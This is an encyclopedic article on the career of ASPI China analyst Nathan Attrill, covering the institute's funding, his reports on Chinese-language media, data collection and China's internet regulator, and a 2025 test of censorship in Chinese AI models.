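# Nathan Attrill: career and research as a China analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute

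## Education and posts, as recorded in author notes

Nathan Attrill is a China analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. He holds a doctorate from the Australian National University (ANU) and writes mainly about the Chinese Communist Party, its institutions and its methods of influence. Since 2025, much of that writing has been about Taiwan. He has worked at ASPI twice, first around 2020 and 2021 and again from some time before mid-2025.

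Most of the evidence for Attrill's career comes from author notes, the short biographies that publishers print with articles and reports. Contributors often supply these notes themselves, and many are undated. They are good evidence that he held a post, but much less reliable for when he started or left.

### ASPI, its owner and its funders

The Australian government owns ASPI, which it founded in 2001 to give ministers advice on defence and strategy from outside the public service and to inform public debate. According to ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025), the institute is a company whose council the defence minister appoints, with one seat for a nominee of the opposition leader. It had 66 staff in June 2025, 50 of them in Canberra.

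The Department of Defence provided 45.5 per cent of ASPI's revenue in the year to June 2025 through a core funding contract. ASPI attributes the widening of its funding base to other Australian government bodies, so the remaining 54.5 per cent does not measure its independence from the government. State, territory and local governments contributed A$529,000. Defence companies gave about A$398,000, including A$150,000 from Thales Australia to support ASPI's annual defence conference. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group based in New York, paid about A$151,000 for work on the human rights implications of AI. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), which has Attrill as one of its eight authors, covered the same subject in December 2025.

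The dispute over this money is mostly a dispute about China. An institute funded largely from the defence budget, with some money from arms makers, has a reason to present China as a threat, since a more threatening China strengthens the case for defence spending and for research about it. That incentive does not by itself point to an error in any report, but the suspicion is fair to raise because funders can influence which questions an institute asks without changing its answers, and checking the footnotes would not reveal this.

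ASPI replies by pointing to its disclosure of funding and the number of its funders. In the *2023-24 Annual Report* (2024), ASPI's chair, Gai Brodtmann, and executive director, Justin Bassi, promised to keep publishing all funding, and the next year's accounts list grants by donor and purpose, down to the cent. ASPI also argues that a diversified funding model is essential to its independence. Disclosure helps because readers can compare a grant with a report on the same subject. The diversity argument is weaker while many of the additional funders belong to the same government.

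In 2024 the argument turned to how much control the government should have. Peter Varghese, a former head of the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, reviewed Commonwealth funding for strategic policy research. He delivered his report in July, and the government responded publicly on 19 December. By ASPI's account, Varghese recognised its history of groundbreaking analysis, including on China and human rights. But he wanted a Department of Defence observer on ASPI's council, Commonwealth funding for its Washington office to end, and competitive grants to replace direct operating funds from 2027. The government agreed to stop funding the Washington office when existing contracts ended in mid-2025.

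ASPI's staff defended its independence in the newspapers. The headline on Bassi's article in *The Australian* that December was that "command and control will crush ASPI's independence". In January 2025 Euan Graham, an ASPI analyst, replied to the historian James Curran in the *Australian Financial Review*, and the headline was that ASPI "is and will remain independent". The two headlines are hard to reconcile, although editors usually write headlines, so they are weak evidence of what Bassi and Graham thought. If the government could crush ASPI's independence by changing how it funds and supervises the institute, that independence has always depended partly on the government's restraint. By October 2025 Brodtmann and Bassi were writing more mildly that the review had confirmed the need for independent think tanks, while "presenting some funding challenges".

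The ASPI name on the cover does little to support or discredit the claims about China in Attrill's reports. Their credibility depends on the documents, company records and tests behind them.

### Doctoral research on China's provinces

The fullest account of Attrill's earlier life is an undated author note on Policy Forum, a public policy website based at ANU. He comes from New Zealand and worked in its public service. The note says he had also spent time studying and researching in China "over the last six years", which does not mean he lived there for six years. Because the note puts his first post at ASPI in the past, it is very unlikely to predate 2021, so the six years probably began no earlier than the mid-2010s.

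The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney, introduced him in an earlier note as a doctoral student in policy and governance at ANU's Crawford School of Public Policy. His subjects were domestic Chinese politics, the institutions and history of the Communist Party, and "the political economy of deindustrialisation and revitalisation". Political economy is the study of how political power and economic interests affect each other. Deindustrialisation is the loss of factories and their jobs, and revitalisation is the Chinese government's word for its attempts to revive the old heavy-industry provinces of the north-east.

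In September 2019, Axios' *China's rust belt* quoted Attrill, introducing him as an ANU scholar who studied China's north-east. The story described cities there with quiet streets and empty shops, whose young people had left to deliver packages or wait on tables in the megacities. It cited a Tsinghua University analysis that had found 180 Chinese cities losing people, many of them in the north-east. Attrill told the reporter that opioid addiction was beginning to appear among those who had stayed, and added: "There's a depression settling in that there is no future." This was an interview observation with no figures attached, but it does show that his interest in industrial decline extended to the people left behind.

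He had the doctorate by 16 July 2021, when the Australian Institute of International Affairs (2021) described him as holding a PhD from the Crawford School, with research on the political economy of development in China's provinces and on Chinese foreign policy. Provinces suit research on political economy well because one party governs them all under national plans made in Beijing, yet their economies have developed very differently. A scholar can therefore study what local politics contributes while holding much else constant.

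These notes give the field of Attrill's doctorate but not the title, year, question, method or conclusions of his thesis. The Lowy Institute's wording and the Axios interview both suggest that it was about the north-east, but that is a guess.

The notes also show how his interests changed. Both the student note and the later Policy Forum note list the party's institutions, but the later one replaces deindustrialisation with the party's "systems of influence" and relations between Australia and China. In his first job at ASPI, which he took between the two notes, he worked on the party's influence abroad.

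### The first period at ASPI

In that job, Attrill was a researcher at ASPI's International Cyber Policy Centre, which studied cyber policy, technology and foreign interference. APO, an online library of policy research, lists two reports from this period. *The influence environment* is about Chinese-language media in Australia, and *China's cyber vision* is about the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator and censor.

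The dates of the two reports roughly show when Attrill held the job. *The influence environment* came out in December 2020 and drew on detailed research into 24 media organisations, so he had presumably been working on it for some months. In *China's cyber vision*, published in November 2021, ASPI wrote that he "was" a researcher at the centre, so he had left by then. The Australian Institute of International Affairs did not mention ASPI in its July 2021 note on him, which would fit an earlier departure, but the note is only two sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence.

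After leaving ASPI he was "a China scholar with The Australian National University", according to Policy Forum. That could mean a salaried position, a fellowship or a looser affiliation. Axios had also called him a scholar in 2019, when he may well have still been a student. It is also unclear how long he was with the university after leaving ASPI.

### From the cyber centre to the technology program

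While he was away, the Cyber, Technology and Security Program replaced the cyber centre on ASPI's list of programs. ASPI was using the new name by its 2023–24 annual report, which covers the year to June 2024.

The best evidence that ASPI's Cyber, Technology and Security Program grew out of its International Cyber Policy Centre is the institute's email newsletter, the *Daily Cyber & Tech Digest*. In May 2023, *Britain and Japan to reach new defense and technology agreement* gave a feedback address for the digest that began with "icpc", the centre's initials. Two years later the digest was coming from the program, with practically the same description of its subjects: cybersecurity, critical technologies, foreign interference and disinformation. The change probably happened between the middle of 2023 and the middle of 2024, though it could have been slightly earlier, since email addresses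 often stay in use after reorganisations. ASPI's 2024–25 report describes the program without mentioning a predecessor, so the succession is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

The program's cyber, technology and security reports made up ten of the 34 publications that ASPI counted in 2024–25. The program also runs the Critical Technology Tracker, a website that compares countries' research performance in 64 technologies.

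### The return to ASPI

*Persuasive technologies in China*, one of those ten reports, is the earliest sign of Attrill's return. It appeared on 26 November 2024 and lists him second of five authors. It shows that he worked with ASPI's staff that year, but not that ASPI employed him, because ASPI also publishes outside authors, including university lecturers.

A research project on Australia and Taiwan does not establish an earlier date. Macquarie University's catalogue entry for The Conversation's *What is Taiwan and why is it important* (2025) dates the project from August 2024 to December 2025, and Attrill co-authored the resulting report. But the entry names only Mei-fen Kuo, a Macquarie lecturer, as chief investigator, and does not include the date Attrill joined.

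That leaves about three years, from November 2021 at the latest to November 2024, in which the undated ANU affiliation is the only post on record. The notes do not show how much of that time it filled, or whether he did other work alongside it or afterwards.

ASPI first clearly stated Attrill's new job around May 2025, when he wrote about Taiwan's defences against cyberattack in *The Monthly Roundup*, a special edition of the digest (Attrill, 2025). It introduced him as a China analyst in the Cyber, Technology and Security Program and editor of *State of the Strait*, a weekly newsletter on Chinese pressure against Taiwan. ASPI had announced the newsletter in *To counter China's coercion of Taiwan, we must track it better*, an article on its commentary site, The Strategist. It argued that other trackers followed China's military moves, but that no widely trusted one also covered political,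 economic, legal and diplomatic pressure. The editorship gave Attrill a standing job on Taiwan, although his program's name doesn't indicate that focus.

Attrill's title varies across author notes. *Australian public and institutional responses to Taiwan Strait crises* (Harrison, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) lists him in October 2025 as a senior analyst at ASPI. Two months later, the report on Chinese AI by Ryan and colleagues lists him as a China analyst with the Cyber, Technology and Security Program. In April 2026, the essay collection *Taiwan matters* (Keary, Attrill and colleagues, 2026) again lists him as a senior analyst, with the same program.

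These titles are unlikely to reflect a promotion, a demotion and a second promotion within six months. "China analyst" describes Attrill's subject and "senior analyst" his rank, so he could be both. However, Fergus Ryan, the report's first author, is listed as a senior analyst in December and Attrill is not, which counts against this explanation. Perhaps someone reused an old line about Attrill. He had the senior title by October 2025, but whether he already had it when he came back is unknown.

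The April 2026 note is the latest that gives his post. The Strategist continued to publish his articles during 2026, most of them about Taiwan, but his author page there does not state a position. ASPI has meanwhile rearranged its programs again. In November 2026, the site menu on the page for ASPI's *The People's Liberation Army Southern Theatre Command* (2026) included a separate Artificial Intelligence and Security Program containing a China and AI Policy Centre. Attrill's work on Chinese AI would fit there, but the April note lists him in the Cyber, Technology and Security Program.

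## Research from Chinese documents and company records, 2020–2021

Between December 2020 and November 2021, ASPI published three reports that Attrill wrote with colleagues at its cyber centre. They cover Chinese-language media in Australia, the data that Chinese technology companies collect abroad, and China's internet regulator. The findings can't be credited to Attrill alone, because joint authorship does not show who wrote which part.

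The reports draw mostly on material that a patient reader of Chinese could look up, such as company registers, laws, official biographies and lists of conference delegates. These records are good evidence of who owns a company or who answers to whom, but much poorer evidence of what an editor, a firm or a foreign government then did. Most of the doubts about the three reports stem from this limitation.

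### Chinese-language media in Australia

*The influence environment* (Joske, Li and colleagues, 2020) studied 24 Chinese-language media organisations, including the main newspapers in the capital cities, leading news websites and the most popular accounts on WeChat, the Chinese social media app. Attrill wrote it with Alex Joske, an analyst at the centre; Lin Li, a researcher; and Alexandra Pascoe, a research intern. The Department of Home Affairs gave ASPI A$230,000 towards the work, and the paper recommends that several agencies, including Home Affairs, deal more closely with WeChat. That is a reason to read the recommendations warily, though it has little bearing on the counts.

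The United Front Work Department, the most important party body here, runs the party's effort to win over people and groups outside its ranks. Since 2018 it has controlled China News Service, the country's second-largest news agency and the main state outlet for Chinese communities abroad. Joske and colleagues called the department's approach "influencing people to influence content". Officials cultivate publishers and editors, who then carry the party's line in outlets the party does not own.

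The paper traces this by checking each outlet for five kinds of tie to China. The totals below are sums of its entries for the 24 organisations, and the last two columns give its entries for Australia's two public broadcasters.

| Tie | Outlets, of 24 | ABC Chinese | SBS Mandarin and Cantonese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of party funding or ownership | 4 | No | No |
| Known partnership with Chinese state media | 11 | No | Yes |
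| Attendance at the united front's media forum | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| WeChat account registered in China | 20 | Yes | No |
| Known involvement in united front groups | 12 | No | No |

(In their text, Joske and colleagues give 17 for the forum, one more than their own entries add up to.)

Each of the five ties in the table gives the party a way to influence an outlet, but does not show that anyone used it. The ties also differ greatly in strength. Party ownership gives control, while the forum is a gathering of a few days, held every two years since 2001, with speeches by officials, workshops and sightseeing. About 93 Australian outlets have sent someone. Only Vision Times and the Epoch Times, which has links to the Falun Gong spiritual movement, have none of the five ties. Another five outlets have only a WeChat account registered in China, which the authors explain is nearly a requirement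 for doing business on the app. The ABC has two ties, although its reporters obtained the orders in which managers of a Melbourne radio station told a host not to let callers criticise the Chinese government.

The report's best work is on ownership. Nan Hai Culture and Media Group runs WeSydney, which was then Australia's third most popular WeChat account. On paper, Nan Hai belongs entirely to its founder, Li Bing. Two months after Nan Hai was created in 2011, a second company was set up, with Li owning 10 per cent and a Hong Kong company owning the rest. The report links all five of the Hong Kong company's shareholders to the United Front Work Department or to a government office that the department later absorbed. The second company bought an eight-storey office building in central Sydney for A$15.1 million, and Nan Hai shares an office there. WeChat's records list the owner of the WeSydney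 account as a Beijing company that China News Service controls.

From this, Joske and colleagues suggested that the building may fund or subsidise Nan Hai's media. The records establish that Li has a business partnership with the united front system and that a united front company has administrative control of the account, but they do not include a payment from the building to the newsroom. The payments that Joske and colleagues do document, citing a 2016 *Sydney Morning Herald* investigation, were for an annual lantern festival.

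WeChat matters more to the argument than any owner does. The app has two connected versions, Weixin for mainland China and WeChat for everybody else. A media company that registers a public account on the international version can post four times a month. On Weixin it can post daily, but it must register the account to a person or organisation in China, where Chinese law and heavier censorship apply. Four posts a month is hardly enough for a news outlet, so all ten of the most popular Australian news accounts in 2019 had registered in China. The censorship rules are unwritten, so editors guess what is allowed. One editor told the news site Quartz in 2020 that she used the *People's Daily* and Xinhua, two of the party-state's main news outlets, as a guide.

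This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on a secret agent or a sympathetic proprietor. It rests on a business rule that affects outlets equally, whether they share Beijing's politics or have no interest in them. *Australia must protect its Chinese-language media*, published in ASPI's The Strategist, gives a timely example. WeChat took down a post by the prime minister, Scott Morrison, and put up a notice about content that might mislead or distort historical events. The number of people this reaches is less certain. WeChat told a Senate committee that it had 690,000 daily users in Australia, while other reports put the number of users above 3 million. The first figure may leave out people who installed the app in China, and the second isn't a count of daily users.

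Joske and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence on whether the ties change what readers see. They lacked the time and resources for a full content analysis, and the pandemic limited interviews, so they compared coverage of two events in mid-2020. On 1 July, the day after China passed its national security law for Hong Kong, Sydney Today published 40 articles, three of them from Chinese state media. State media supplied three of the 15 articles on the 1688 group's website and all eight from Australia Pacific Media Group, whose owner has a joint venture with the united front system. That is what one would expect if money influences coverage, but it is a single day and one outlet. The second event was a police search of a New South Wales politician's home and office. Sydney Today translated Australian press reports of the search but cut the passages on a staffer's united front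 links. The ABC and SBS reported those links in full, despite their own ties to China listed in the table.

A critic on Pearls and Irritations, an Australian opinion site, complained that the report never defines influence or explains how to observe and measure it. That is mostly fair, because although Joske and colleagues describe the channels carefully, they use "influence" for both a party-owned radio group and a website whose editor once attended a forum. Only with such a broad meaning can they defend saying both that the party directly controls few outlets and that the claim that Beijing controls or influences most of them is "broadly accurate".

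The more basic objection came from the University of Technology Sydney, which had published a study of the same media well before ASPI did. The subtitle of that study, *Chinese-Language Media in Australia* (Sun 2016), included "opportunities" as well as "challenges". In November 2021, UTS (2021) objected that the press and some think tanks kept portraying these media as part of an "influence environment", the title of ASPI's own study. It argued that influence also runs the other way, because Mandarin speakers in Australia post about their lives there and give people in China a favourable picture of the country that no Australian embassy could produce. Australian politicians also use the same outlets to reach voters.

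Yu (2023), a media scholar at RMIT University in Melbourne, went further, saying ASPI had argued that these outlets are primarily instruments of the Communist Party and had questioned whether such heavily censored platforms should operate in Australia at all. The first claim overstates what ASPI published, since Joske and colleagues wanted more public money for Chinese-language journalism, including scholarships and subsidised syndication. The second is more accurate, because they recommended barring social media companies that refuse to meet Australian standards. They also cited Yu's own observation that WeChat users in Australia were privately debunking Beijing's claims about anti-Chinese racism, which is hard to reconcile with a picture of passive readers.

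The two sides are partly compatible, since an app can let ordinary users show Australia in a good light while its rules keep criticism of Beijing out of the news. The UTS objection is a reason not to treat the sector mainly as a security problem. It also exposes a gap in the ASPI study, which traced ownership and content but did not ask readers what they believed.

### From company data to state access

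Attrill wrote *Supply chains and the global data collection ecosystem* with Samantha Hoffman, ASPI's analyst of Chinese security and politics. It came out on 8 June 2021 as part of a project that maps the overseas business of 27 Chinese technology companies, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and the genetics company BGI. The idea of such an ecosystem came from Hoffman. In 2019 she studied GTCOM, a Beijing translation company, and described a "massive and global data collection ecosystem", as quoted in the South China Morning Post.

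ASPI explained in The Strategist's *Mapping China's Tech Giants* (2021) that most of the 27 companies collect and process vast amounts of personal or organisational data, from social media accounts to city sensors and biomedical records. The project's database had more than 3,800 entries for their activities abroad. BGI, for example, had signed agreements for Covid-19 testing laboratories in Angola, Australia and the United Arab Emirates, and Huawei had agreed to supply "smart city" systems to Saudi Arabia. Such companies can obtain foreign data through ordinary business, without hacking, because customers hand it over in return for a service. Hoffman and Attrill thought this more dangerous than hacking because a state that controls the company can get the data without an attack, which ASPI compared to turning on a tap.

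China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, provide assistance, and cooperate in" intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. The Data Security Law followed two days after the report came out. It requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies seek data for national security or criminal investigations, after an internal state approval process. According to an analysis in the online journal China Leadership Monitor, the law is the culmination of more than a decade of regulation. It mainly covers data that Chinese nationals, and firms with operations in China, generate inside the country, but over the same period regulators came to define China's internet as extending beyond its borders. A Chinese company's foreign data is therefore most exposed when the company stores it in China or staff there can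 open it. Its exposure is less clear when it stays on a server abroad under another country's privacy law.

A technical standard can fix what a device records, in what format, and how systems exchange data. By putting state resources into setting standards, Beijing can help determine what data there is to collect and how easily it could be combined later. This is the most forward-looking part of the argument. It is also the hardest to test, because a standard that suits a security agency may suit every other user too.

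Together, the steps show that many Chinese companies hold foreign data and that the state has the legal power to demand at least some of it, but not that it has done so in any given case. Evidence of access would be a request, a transfer, or the later use of data that could have come from nowhere else.

Some evidence comes closer to showing state access to company data. GTCOM belongs to a state-owned publishing group under the party's propaganda department, so the state has little need for a statute to obtain its data. Joske and colleagues also describe experiments by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which found that WeChat analysed files sent between users outside China and used the results to improve censorship inside the country. The experiments show a Chinese company surveilling foreigners, but they don't show an intelligence agency reading those users' messages, which Joske and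 colleagues say governments should assume happens.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence of restraint, since the intelligence law forbids companies to talk about them. A government choosing a supplier for its hospitals or traffic cameras also cannot wait for proof, and may reasonably act on the legal power alone. But American agencies can also legally compel American companies to hand over data, so that power alone does not set Chinese companies apart. ASPI attributes the difference to the party-state around Chinese companies. In practice, the difference is that an American company can fight an order in an independent court, and sometimes wins.

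A companion report by Fergus Ryan, Audrey Fritz and Daria Impiombato, *Reining in China's technology giants*, covered the same 27 companies. It found that regulators were using the pandemic to tighten supervision of businesses that had grown for a decade with fairly light oversight. The companies had therefore not always been obedient arms of the state, and in June 2021 the party was still building its control over their data.

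The same digest covered the New York share listing of Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Two days after the listing, the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a review of Didi's data security, and soon afterwards it ordered app stores to remove the company's app. In 2022 it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan, or US$1.2 billion. The state could discipline a large company over data, but it had to do so in public, after the company had already gone ahead with a foreign listing.

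### The regulator and its conference

*China's cyber vision* examines that regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Attrill wrote it with Audrey Fritz, a researcher at the centre who had also contributed work on censorship to the media report. The regulator grew out of the party's old office for external propaganda, and its staff also serve as the party office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Attrill and Fritz wanted to know who controls the regulator and what that implies for its work abroad. In *China's vision to shape global internet governance*, published in The Strategist, they argued that the party has no single organ for foreign influence, so one has to identify the leaders who coordinate the many organs involved to understand this work.

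Their main example is Zhuang Rongwen. He ran the state regulator, which helped decide what Chinese people could read online, while also serving as a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. He also held a post at the World Internet Conference, a yearly gathering of officials and technology executives in Wuzhen, near Shanghai, where China hosted foreigners it hoped to persuade.

Beijing publishes its officials' posts but keeps the minutes of their meetings secret, so a chart of who holds which post is often the best evidence an outsider can get. Here it supports the claim that the conference is a party project, but it is weaker evidence of Zhuang's own importance, because officials in China routinely hold party and state posts together. A chart also makes a bureaucracy look tidier than it is. Attrill and Fritz wrote of a "highly organised, national policy system". Lee (2022), writing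 for the French think tank IFRI, called the same set of institutions, which includes the regulator, the commission above it and the industry ministry, a "noodle bowl". Both descriptions can be true, with firm direction at the top and overlapping agencies underneath, but Lee's makes it more plausible that the regulator sometimes loses disputes.

China promotes cyber sovereignty at Wuzhen, the principle that each state may control the networks, data and online content within its territory. Xi argued for it there in 2015. Most governments accept a mild version, since they all apply their own laws online. The dispute is over whether the principle also entitles a state to cut its citizens off from foreign news and to exclude companies and civil society from decisions about how the internet works.

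Controlling a conference gives the hosts influence abroad only if they set the agenda, foreign guests accept the principle of internet sovereignty, and the guests' governments act on it. The hosts do set the agenda, but they had trouble persuading guests from the start. At the first conference, in 2014, organisers pushed a draft declaration endorsing the principle under the doors of guests' hotel rooms late at night and asked for any changes by morning. Some guests objected, and the organisers never issued the declaration. Seven years later, Attrill and Fritz found little Western support for China's position.

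For the last step, their evidence that censorship on the Chinese model had spread to East Africa is one article from 2017, which is far too little to support the claim. Governments in the region had their own reasons to silence critics before elections, and could have copied methods from many countries. A convincing case would need something like a law that borrows Chinese wording, or officials who trained in China and drafted the rules when they came home, though even then the training would explain more than the conference.

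The aim, at least, is well documented. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) describes China as promoting its norms in existing international bodies while creating new bodies to replace them. The commission advises US lawmakers who already see China as a rival, but the conference fits its description. In July 2022 the organisers turned it into a permanent international organisation with headquarters in Beijing. In 2025 it held a regional summit in Hong Kong in April as well as its usual meeting in Wuzhen in November.

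The regulator has gained more influence at home than the conference has abroad. Since September 2025, rules it issued with three other agencies have required labels on AI-generated text, images and video. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the penalties it can impose.

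## Research on China's use of artificial intelligence, 2025–2026

The Cyberspace Administration also helps decide what Chinese AI models may produce. It is one of two agencies that oversee TC260, the committee that writes China's technical standards for AI. A standard issued in 2025 sets numerical thresholds for applying the party's political limits. Developers must test a model against a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, such as those that breach "core socialist values", and fewer than 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

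The rules do not specify what a model should do when a user shows it an existing picture. Ryan and colleagues tested this case in *The party's AI*, a December 2025 report that Attrill wrote with seven others.

### The authors and the four areas

Fergus Ryan, the first author, reported on China for a News Corp publication before he joined ASPI, according to ChinaFile. Bethany Allen, the second author, heads ASPI's China investigations. She was earlier a lead reporter on the China Cables, an investigation of leaked documents about the detention camps in Xinjiang, according to The Wire China. Attrill is listed fifth of eight. The report's chapters are not credited to individuals, but two of the authors are data specialists, so the model test is probably more their work than his. The chapters based on Chinese documents are closer to his work in 2020 and 2021.

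The report covers four areas: the censorship of politically sensitive images, AI in criminal justice, the automation of online censorship, and AI systems that Chinese companies use abroad. A further chapter covers the surveillance of ethnic minorities. Ryan and colleagues chose areas where the technology was changing quickly, new evidence had appeared or the risks to human rights were growing. They acknowledge that these areas do not represent Chinese AI as a whole. The choice also suited the funder, since the money came from a program that exists to expose autocrats' use of AI and to support open-source tools for dissidents, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post* (2025).

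The part on companies abroad is mostly about fishing, and it shows only a weak link between AI and abuse. A state-owned company reports that Sea Eagle AI, software that predicts where tuna will be, raised its Atlantic catch per vessel by 13.8 per cent, and that all its tuna longliners now use it. In 2024 Vanuatu police and the US Coast Guard found that one of the company's boats had broken a rule on recording the weight of its catch, a violation that does not require AI.

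### How the image test worked

The test used 200 images. Of these, 160 cover twelve topics that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre (20 images), Falun Gong (13) and the 2019 Hong Kong protests (19). The other 40 are controls that should not trigger censorship, including images of Black Lives Matter marches, Xi Jinping at international events and Chinese propaganda posters. In their summary, Ryan and colleagues describe all 200 as likely to trigger censorship, which contradicts this design.

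They compared four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, Baidu's Ernie 4.5VL, Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5V and DeepSeek VL2) with two American models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). They ran Qwen and GLM through both the developer's own international service and a US hosting company, which made eight set-ups in total.

The researchers first gave each model a line stating its name and developer, then asked it to describe the image in a few sentences and to "explain the likely context, meaning or significance". They asked in English, in Simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) and in Traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong), three times each. That gave 72 attempts per image and 14,400 in all.

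Ryan and colleagues scored the results in four ways:

- They counted how often a model answered at all.
- They searched the answers for words that belong to the topic, such as "crackdown" for Tiananmen, and for words that signal caution, such as "avoid" or "careful". For the cautious words they also searched the reasoning that some models write out before answering.
- They checked whether the answer came in the script of the question.
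- They measured how far apart two answers were in meaning. A separate language model turned each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its content. For two vectors u and v, the cosine distance is 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|), so 0 means nearly identical answers and 1 means no overlap. They then subtracted the usual distance for the control images.

One of the photographs shows a protest against China's treatment of the Uyghurs, with a British flag and a placard reading "It's time to call it genocide". Asked in English, Qwen described the placards, explained that Uyghurs abroad were pressing Western governments to act, and added that China denies the charge and calls its policies counterterrorism and poverty alleviation. Asked in Simplified Chinese, Qwen called the placards false accusations based on "prejudice and lies" and praised ethnic unity in Xinjiang. The distance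 between the two answers is 0.39.

The same photograph shows a weakness in the scoring, which counts words and so can't distinguish quoting a phrase from endorsing it. Ryan and colleagues treat "terrorism" and "poverty alleviation" as signs that an answer follows the state's account of Xinjiang. The balanced English answer contains "poverty alleviation" because it attributes the phrase to Beijing. The Chinese answer is pure propaganda but, in translation, contains none of the four sample terms they give for Xinjiang. Their full word lists are longer and may catch the Chinese answer.

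The distance between answers has a similar problem. For a portrait of Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, Gemini named her and DeepSeek described a person in a blue blazer at a desk. Those answers are 0.43 apart, further than the two opposed accounts of the Uyghur protest, although DeepSeek may not have recognised her. Qwen was shown a graph of infant deaths during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that led to mass famine. Its English answer blamed forced collectivisation and impossible quotas, while its Chinese answer stressed famine and medical shortages, yet the two were only 0.08 apart.

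### What the models refused and left out

Refusals are the clearest result because counting them takes no interpretation. On Alibaba's service, Qwen answered fewer than 30 per cent of the prompts with sensitive images. On a US host, it answered 98 per cent in English, 80 per cent in Simplified Chinese and 65 per cent in Traditional Chinese. GLM answered nearly every prompt on a US host, but on its developer's service it answered no prompts about pictures of party leaders or Uyghur protests. The other four models almost always answered.

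Ryan and colleagues describe this as a contrast between providers in Singapore and the United States. But Alibaba's service has servers in both Singapore and China and does not disclose which location handles a request. The test instead establishes a difference between a developer running its own model and someone else running it.

The table gives their verdicts on whether each set-up showed signs of censorship. They did not apply the later measures to the two set-ups that refused most.

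| Model and host | Refusals | Key terms left out or slanted | Cautious wording | Answers change with language | Answers differ from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | No | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | Not scored | No | No |
| GLM, US host | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| GLM, own service | Yes | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
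| Ernie | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen, US host | In Chinese only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen, own service | Yes | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

In answers about Tiananmen, all four Chinese models tended to avoid the words "crackdown", "reform" and even "Beijing", which the American models used more often. But the Chinese models' answers did not always follow the party line. Ernie's answer about a photograph of the Goddess of Democracy, the statue that protesters put up in the square in 1989, referred to "democratic values within China's authoritarian system" and differed from Gemini's by only 0.02.

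### Possible causes of a refusal

Running the same model on two hosts was the best idea in the design, because it helps separate the model from the filters around it. Alibaba's service returned error messages about "inappropriate content" in the user's input or the model's output, which points to an outside filter. On the US host, Qwen nearly always wrote its refusals itself, so it had probably learned to refuse in training.

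That shows where the refusal arises but not who wanted it. State orders are an obvious possible cause, since the 2025 standard requires refusals on much the same topics. Training data could produce similar omissions without any order. DeepSeek's documentation names a Chinese dataset whose makers filtered it to fit "mainstream Chinese values". A model trained on a censored internet will also lack some facts and repeat the official version of others.

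There is also evidence of corporate caution. Alibaba's service refused 15 per cent of the prompts with control images of protests, mostly foreign ones. That is three times the share of harmless questions that the standard allows a model to refuse, so Alibaba was stricter than the state required if that limit applied to pictures. Caution is not limited to Chinese companies. ChatGPT described Hu Jintao, China's former president, as a man in formal attire, probably because of OpenAI's privacy rules.

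The causes overlap because Chinese law makes companies nervous and also shapes the text they train on. The test supports the claim that several Chinese models give users a censored account, especially in Chinese, and often without any notice that it is censored. It does not support the broader headline of CIVICUS's March 2026 interview with Ryan, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*.

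Other aspects of the method limit what the results can show. The researchers hand-picked 10 to 20 images for each topic and used one wording of the question. They told each model who had made it because this led the models to mention rules and guidelines more. They consider those responses more representative of how developers intend the models to respond, but this choice may also have raised the caution they measured. They could not test the services that people in China use, which require a Chinese phone number or a business account.

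The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and developers often retrain models and change filters, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for models available in late 2026. ASPI has published the answers and word lists, so anyone can rescore the results or put the same question to newer models, although copyright prevents ASPI from republishing the pictures.

### Police, courts and prisons

Ryan and colleagues relied on state media, tenders, police announcements and official social media posts for their research on criminal justice. They warn that officials and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate, and that they did not check the claims in detail. The systems therefore need to be sorted by the strength of the evidence that they are in use.

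The best evidence concerns Shanghai's 206 System, which the company iFlyTek built and the city launched in 2019. It combines data from police, prosecutors and courts, reviews evidence and assesses how dangerous a suspect is. Two academics with inside access used data from 2018 to 2021 to confirm that decisions on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but did not fully disclose the data, the model or its accuracy.

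Shanghai's prosecutors have since added large language models. If a model recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor must explain why and complete an approval form. This differs from normal human oversight, in which a person checks the machine's output without having to justify disagreeing with it.

Other systems appear to be in use, but the evidence comes from the agencies that run them or from state media:

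- A police ministry newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's system had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes.
- Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial-recognition roll call that flags prisoners who seem angry, so that a psychologist can intervene.
- Anhui province launched a system for cases such as theft and dangerous driving in April 2025, and reportedly cut prosecutors' review time by 50 to 70 per cent.
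- Shenzhen's system for judges drafts judgments from facts that the judge confirms. At its launch in 2024 it covered only civil and commercial suits, so it was not yet part of criminal justice.

Some of the most striking examples are plans. A 2023 tender for Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, required software that would "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms", but did not specify which gatherings. Another tender sought patrol drones for a prison in Jiangsu. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court ordered every court to develop an AI system by 2025, but the order is not evidence of what the courts built.

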